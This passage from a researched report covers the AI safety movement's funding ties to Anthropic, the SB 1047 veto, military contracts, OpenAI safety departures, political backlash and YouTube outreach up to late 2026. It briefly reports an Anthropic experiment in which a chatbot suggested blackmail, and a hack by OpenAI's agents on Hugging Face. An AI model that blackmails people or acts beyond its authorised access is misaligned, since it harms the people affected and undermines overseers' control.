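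Askell's remark is defensible, because a company can employ many effective altruists without being run as part of the movement. Amodei's is harder to accept, since her husband co-founded both Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator.

Karnofsky now works at Anthropic himself. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined in January 2025, without an announcement, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of more powerful models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith described joining Anthropic that November to help design Claude's character.

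Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, said he would also sit on its safety committee and observe the for-profit company's board without a vote. Of the four people in Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure, three are now at Anthropic and one helps oversee safety at OpenAI.

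### The money changes direction

When the November story appeared, the question was what wealthy donors had bought at the AI labs. By 2026 Anthropic's founders and employees had become potential donors on a much larger scale. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth in the company. In March 2026 Transformer valued the combined pledge at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in total. By late October the founders' stock was worth about $99 billion and the pledge nearly $80 billion, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A month later Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued it at $112 billion.

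Those sums depend on the share price, and Anthropic's filing to go public calls the pledge "voluntary" and "revocable," so the founders could change their minds and give nothing. They have not said that the money will go to effective altruist causes, and much of it could pay for malaria nets.

Anthropic has separately promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) bars the fund from using those shares for lobbying or political giving. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so its money will not be independent of the company.

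Donations from Anthropic employees are awkward when they go to organizations that judge the company's safety. Karnofsky has acknowledged that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review its work. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, does accept money from large labs. Several other safety groups have published no policy on gifts from the labs' employees.

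*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) raised a related suspicion in the Washington Examiner in September, reporting that allies of Anthropic back organizations that warn about AI. Such backing does not make the warnings false, and Open Philanthropy was paying for work on AI risk before Anthropic existed. But a group that calls itself independent should still say who funds it. Transformer, for example, disclosed in its article on Anthropic's donors that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

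## What did he report about the safety community's standing after Altman's return?

The AI safety community lost much of its influence inside OpenAI after Altman's return and later faced open hostility in Washington. But public attention to its warnings rose sharply in September 2026. De Vynck's later stories cover only part of this because they deal mostly with governments, courts and the military.

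Most of the later stories under De Vynck's name are Prowly entries from autumn 2024. Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so these entries are a better guide to his subjects than to his opinions.

### The California veto

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill covering the most powerful models. Prowly lists two versions of a story about the veto under De Vynck's name. One headline mentions "a win for Big Tech" and the other a setback for regulation. CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill* also called the veto "a major blow" to efforts to rein in the industry.

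The bill would have required developers to send their safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security."

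The veto was a defeat for the safety community, but the bill's passage through the legislature showed that the movement had influence. Legislators had passed it overwhelmingly, and its supporters included Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and some employees of AI companies, according to MPR News' *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024).

The bill also had support outside the technology industry. Prowly credits De Vynck with an analysis of Hollywood's role in the fight, and the National Organization for Women posted a passage from it under the title *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. More than 120 actors and producers, including the "Star Wars" director J.J. Abrams, asked Newsom to sign the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several feminist groups sent similar letters.

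### Selling to the military

De Vynck's authorship is best documented for a story about the national security memorandum on AI that the Biden White House released on October 24, 2024. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research group on peace and security, names him and quotes a line from his coverage. He described the memo as the latest example of the administration's efforts to respond to worries about AI's potential downsides. The headline on Prowly, however, is about ordering the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to use more AI, and the summary mentions competition with China. The administration was pursuing both aims, so it is hard to count the memo as a win or a loss for the safety community.

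Only the headline and summary are available for the next month's story, on Meta, Anthropic and the military, but Fortune (2024) described the same change in more detail. Meta and OpenAI had at first prohibited military uses of their models, and Anthropic had built Claude to be "harmless," but all three had since become more open to military work.

A company can sell to an army and still work hard to keep its systems under human control. Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to the safety community, made the same move as Meta. Some critics see this as a retreat from safety. In an AI Now Institute interview with the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, the host contrasted the companies' earlier talk of safety with their new military sales.

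Some OpenAI employees objected when the company announced a partnership with Anduril, a defense contractor. In internal messages the Post reviewed, they doubted that OpenAI could limit the work to defending against drones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*. The company's leaders defended the deal. The Decoder's article does not name the Post's reporter.

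In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful use" and wanted its contract to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration canceled the company's government contracts and labeled it a national security risk, Fortune (2026) reported, and within hours OpenAI moved to secure its own Pentagon deal. On March 26 a federal judge blocked the order against Anthropic, but her ruling did not settle the case. Anthropic was still cautious enough to lose business over its limits, but it didn't persuade the government, which had another supplier ready.

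### The departures from OpenAI

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo quit in April. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the "superalignment" team, resigned in May. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

Sutskever wrote in his farewell post that he was "confident" OpenAI would build AI that was both safe and beneficial, Fortune reported, and he did not present his departure as a protest. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the memo he had written against Altman the previous autumn. Altman dismantled the superalignment team and, a few weeks later, announced that he would lead a new safety committee, according to Fortune.

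Kokotajlo told Fortune that by August nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term risks of very advanced AI had left. He is a critic of the company and the estimate was his own, but Fortune also named eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. When Mira Murati announced her exit in September, Fortune wrote that OpenAI's leadership would finally be free of executives associated with the attempt to remove Altman.

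Some of this influence moved to a rival when Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic. Their departures are therefore good evidence that the safety community's influence declined at OpenAI, but not that it declined across the industry.

De Vynck does not appear to have covered these departures. In July 2024 Pranshu Verma, Cat Zakrzewski and Nitasha Tiku reported in the Post that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, according to the blog Learning Ecosystems. The whistleblowers said the agreements illegally kept employees from warning regulators about the technology's risks. Two of the three reporters had co-written the story of Altman's firing with De Vynck.

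Another Post story that month, reprinted in the Sun Journal, described hurried safety tests of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. An OpenAI representative denied that the company had skimped on the tests but conceded that the process had been intense. The representative recalled that the staff said afterward, "Let's not do it again."

Republican Senator Grassley cited the Post's whistleblower story in a letter to OpenAI. In another letter, U.S. senators (2024) cited both Post stories and asked whether the company would honor its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Former employees who could no longer change OpenAI from within were helping to put outside pressure on it.

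Commentators at the time mostly thought the safety community had failed. Axios concluded in May 2024 that the "doomers" had lost. In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details and that the conversation about AI safety "feels like it's going nowhere."

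These verdicts were fair about OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker's 2026 investigation argued that the company had systematically abandoned its safety-first mission. But the verdicts were premature about the movement as a whole, since the California legislature passed SB 1047 only a few months later. Leading safety advocates said in interviews in late 2025 that they were undeterred, though that isn't evidence of their influence.

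### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The safety community faced a much less sympathetic government after Donald Trump returned to office. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws, which safety advocates had pursued in California. David Sacks, who served as White House AI and cryptocurrency czar, blamed what he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI.

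The Post reported Sacks's attack in April 2026, in a story the Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. By then Sacks had left the White House and started a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Other super PACs, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump, accused the safety community of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic.

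The suspicion about Anthropic has some basis, because several of the movement's largest donors were early investors in the company. Kokotajlo replied that safety advocates were not raising the alarm to help AI labs. But he conceded that many of them risked being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them. Anthropic has said that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

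Sacks's explanation of the public mood is less convincing. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. If safety donors had created the hostility to AI, existential risk, their main worry, would probably rank higher. But they also fund some work on jobs, so they may have contributed a little.

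The dispute became more bitter after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers." A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name included posts about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The posts don't show that the book caused the attack.

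Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit focused on AI fairness and accountability, blamed the money on both sides for polarizing the field. She said policymakers now saw AI safety as something to either embrace or, like the Trump administration, push back against. She also said AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

### Turning to YouTube

The same Post story is mainly about a change of strategy. Wealthy donors had spent about a decade courting elite institutions and helping sympathetic people get jobs there, but some safety groups now wanted to reach everyone else. The Inquirer's reprint doesn't name a reporter, and neither does Guava News' *Growing Movement Warns AI Could Turn on Humanity* (2026), which lists the Post as its source, so there is no basis for crediting the story to De Vynck.

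The Post's reporter attended an event in Berkeley at the end of an eight-week fellowship for online creators. During the fellowship, 60% of their content had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told the fellows to drop the field's jargon. He had found that saying "I think we might all die" made strangers more interested.

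Paying established creators brought in far more viewers than the groups could reach on their own. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

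However, views are a poor measure of persuasion. Hank Green, the host whose show ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned toward finding the idea that AI would kill us "silly". Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail, and it flopped. After he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, it reached 10 million views. This shows how easily the campaign could reward exaggeration.

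The groups had also found political allies. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge of AI and for companies to be accountable, though these allies did not necessarily share the fear of extinction. The Post added that most experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. It cited no survey for this, and neither had De Vynck's 2023 feature.

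### Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither the company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Perrigo's Time article *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to turn warnings into action.

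Coxon was one cause of the surge. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, also pointed to a hack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Protesters had marched through San Francisco in July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race." The videos may have prepared some of the public for these warnings, but an insider's resignation and a security incident explain the surge more directly.

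More attention also brought more scrutiny of the movement's claims. UW News' *Q&A* (2026) asked five University of Washington researchers to discuss AI's real risks, in response to what it called "a new wave of political and societal fear." Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence was driving decisions that made AI less transparent and concentrated it in fewer hands. That argument assumes the movement has power over those decisions, which its opponents have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

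People who fear extinction from AI still hold senior jobs at the labs. *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Others have given up on working inside the labs. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

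Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), urging safety-minded employees to quit. If many follow his advice, they will give up the strategy of influencing the companies from within.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center's *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. The signers included accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, as well as safety researchers, so the total is a better measure of distrust of Anthropic than of support for the safety community.
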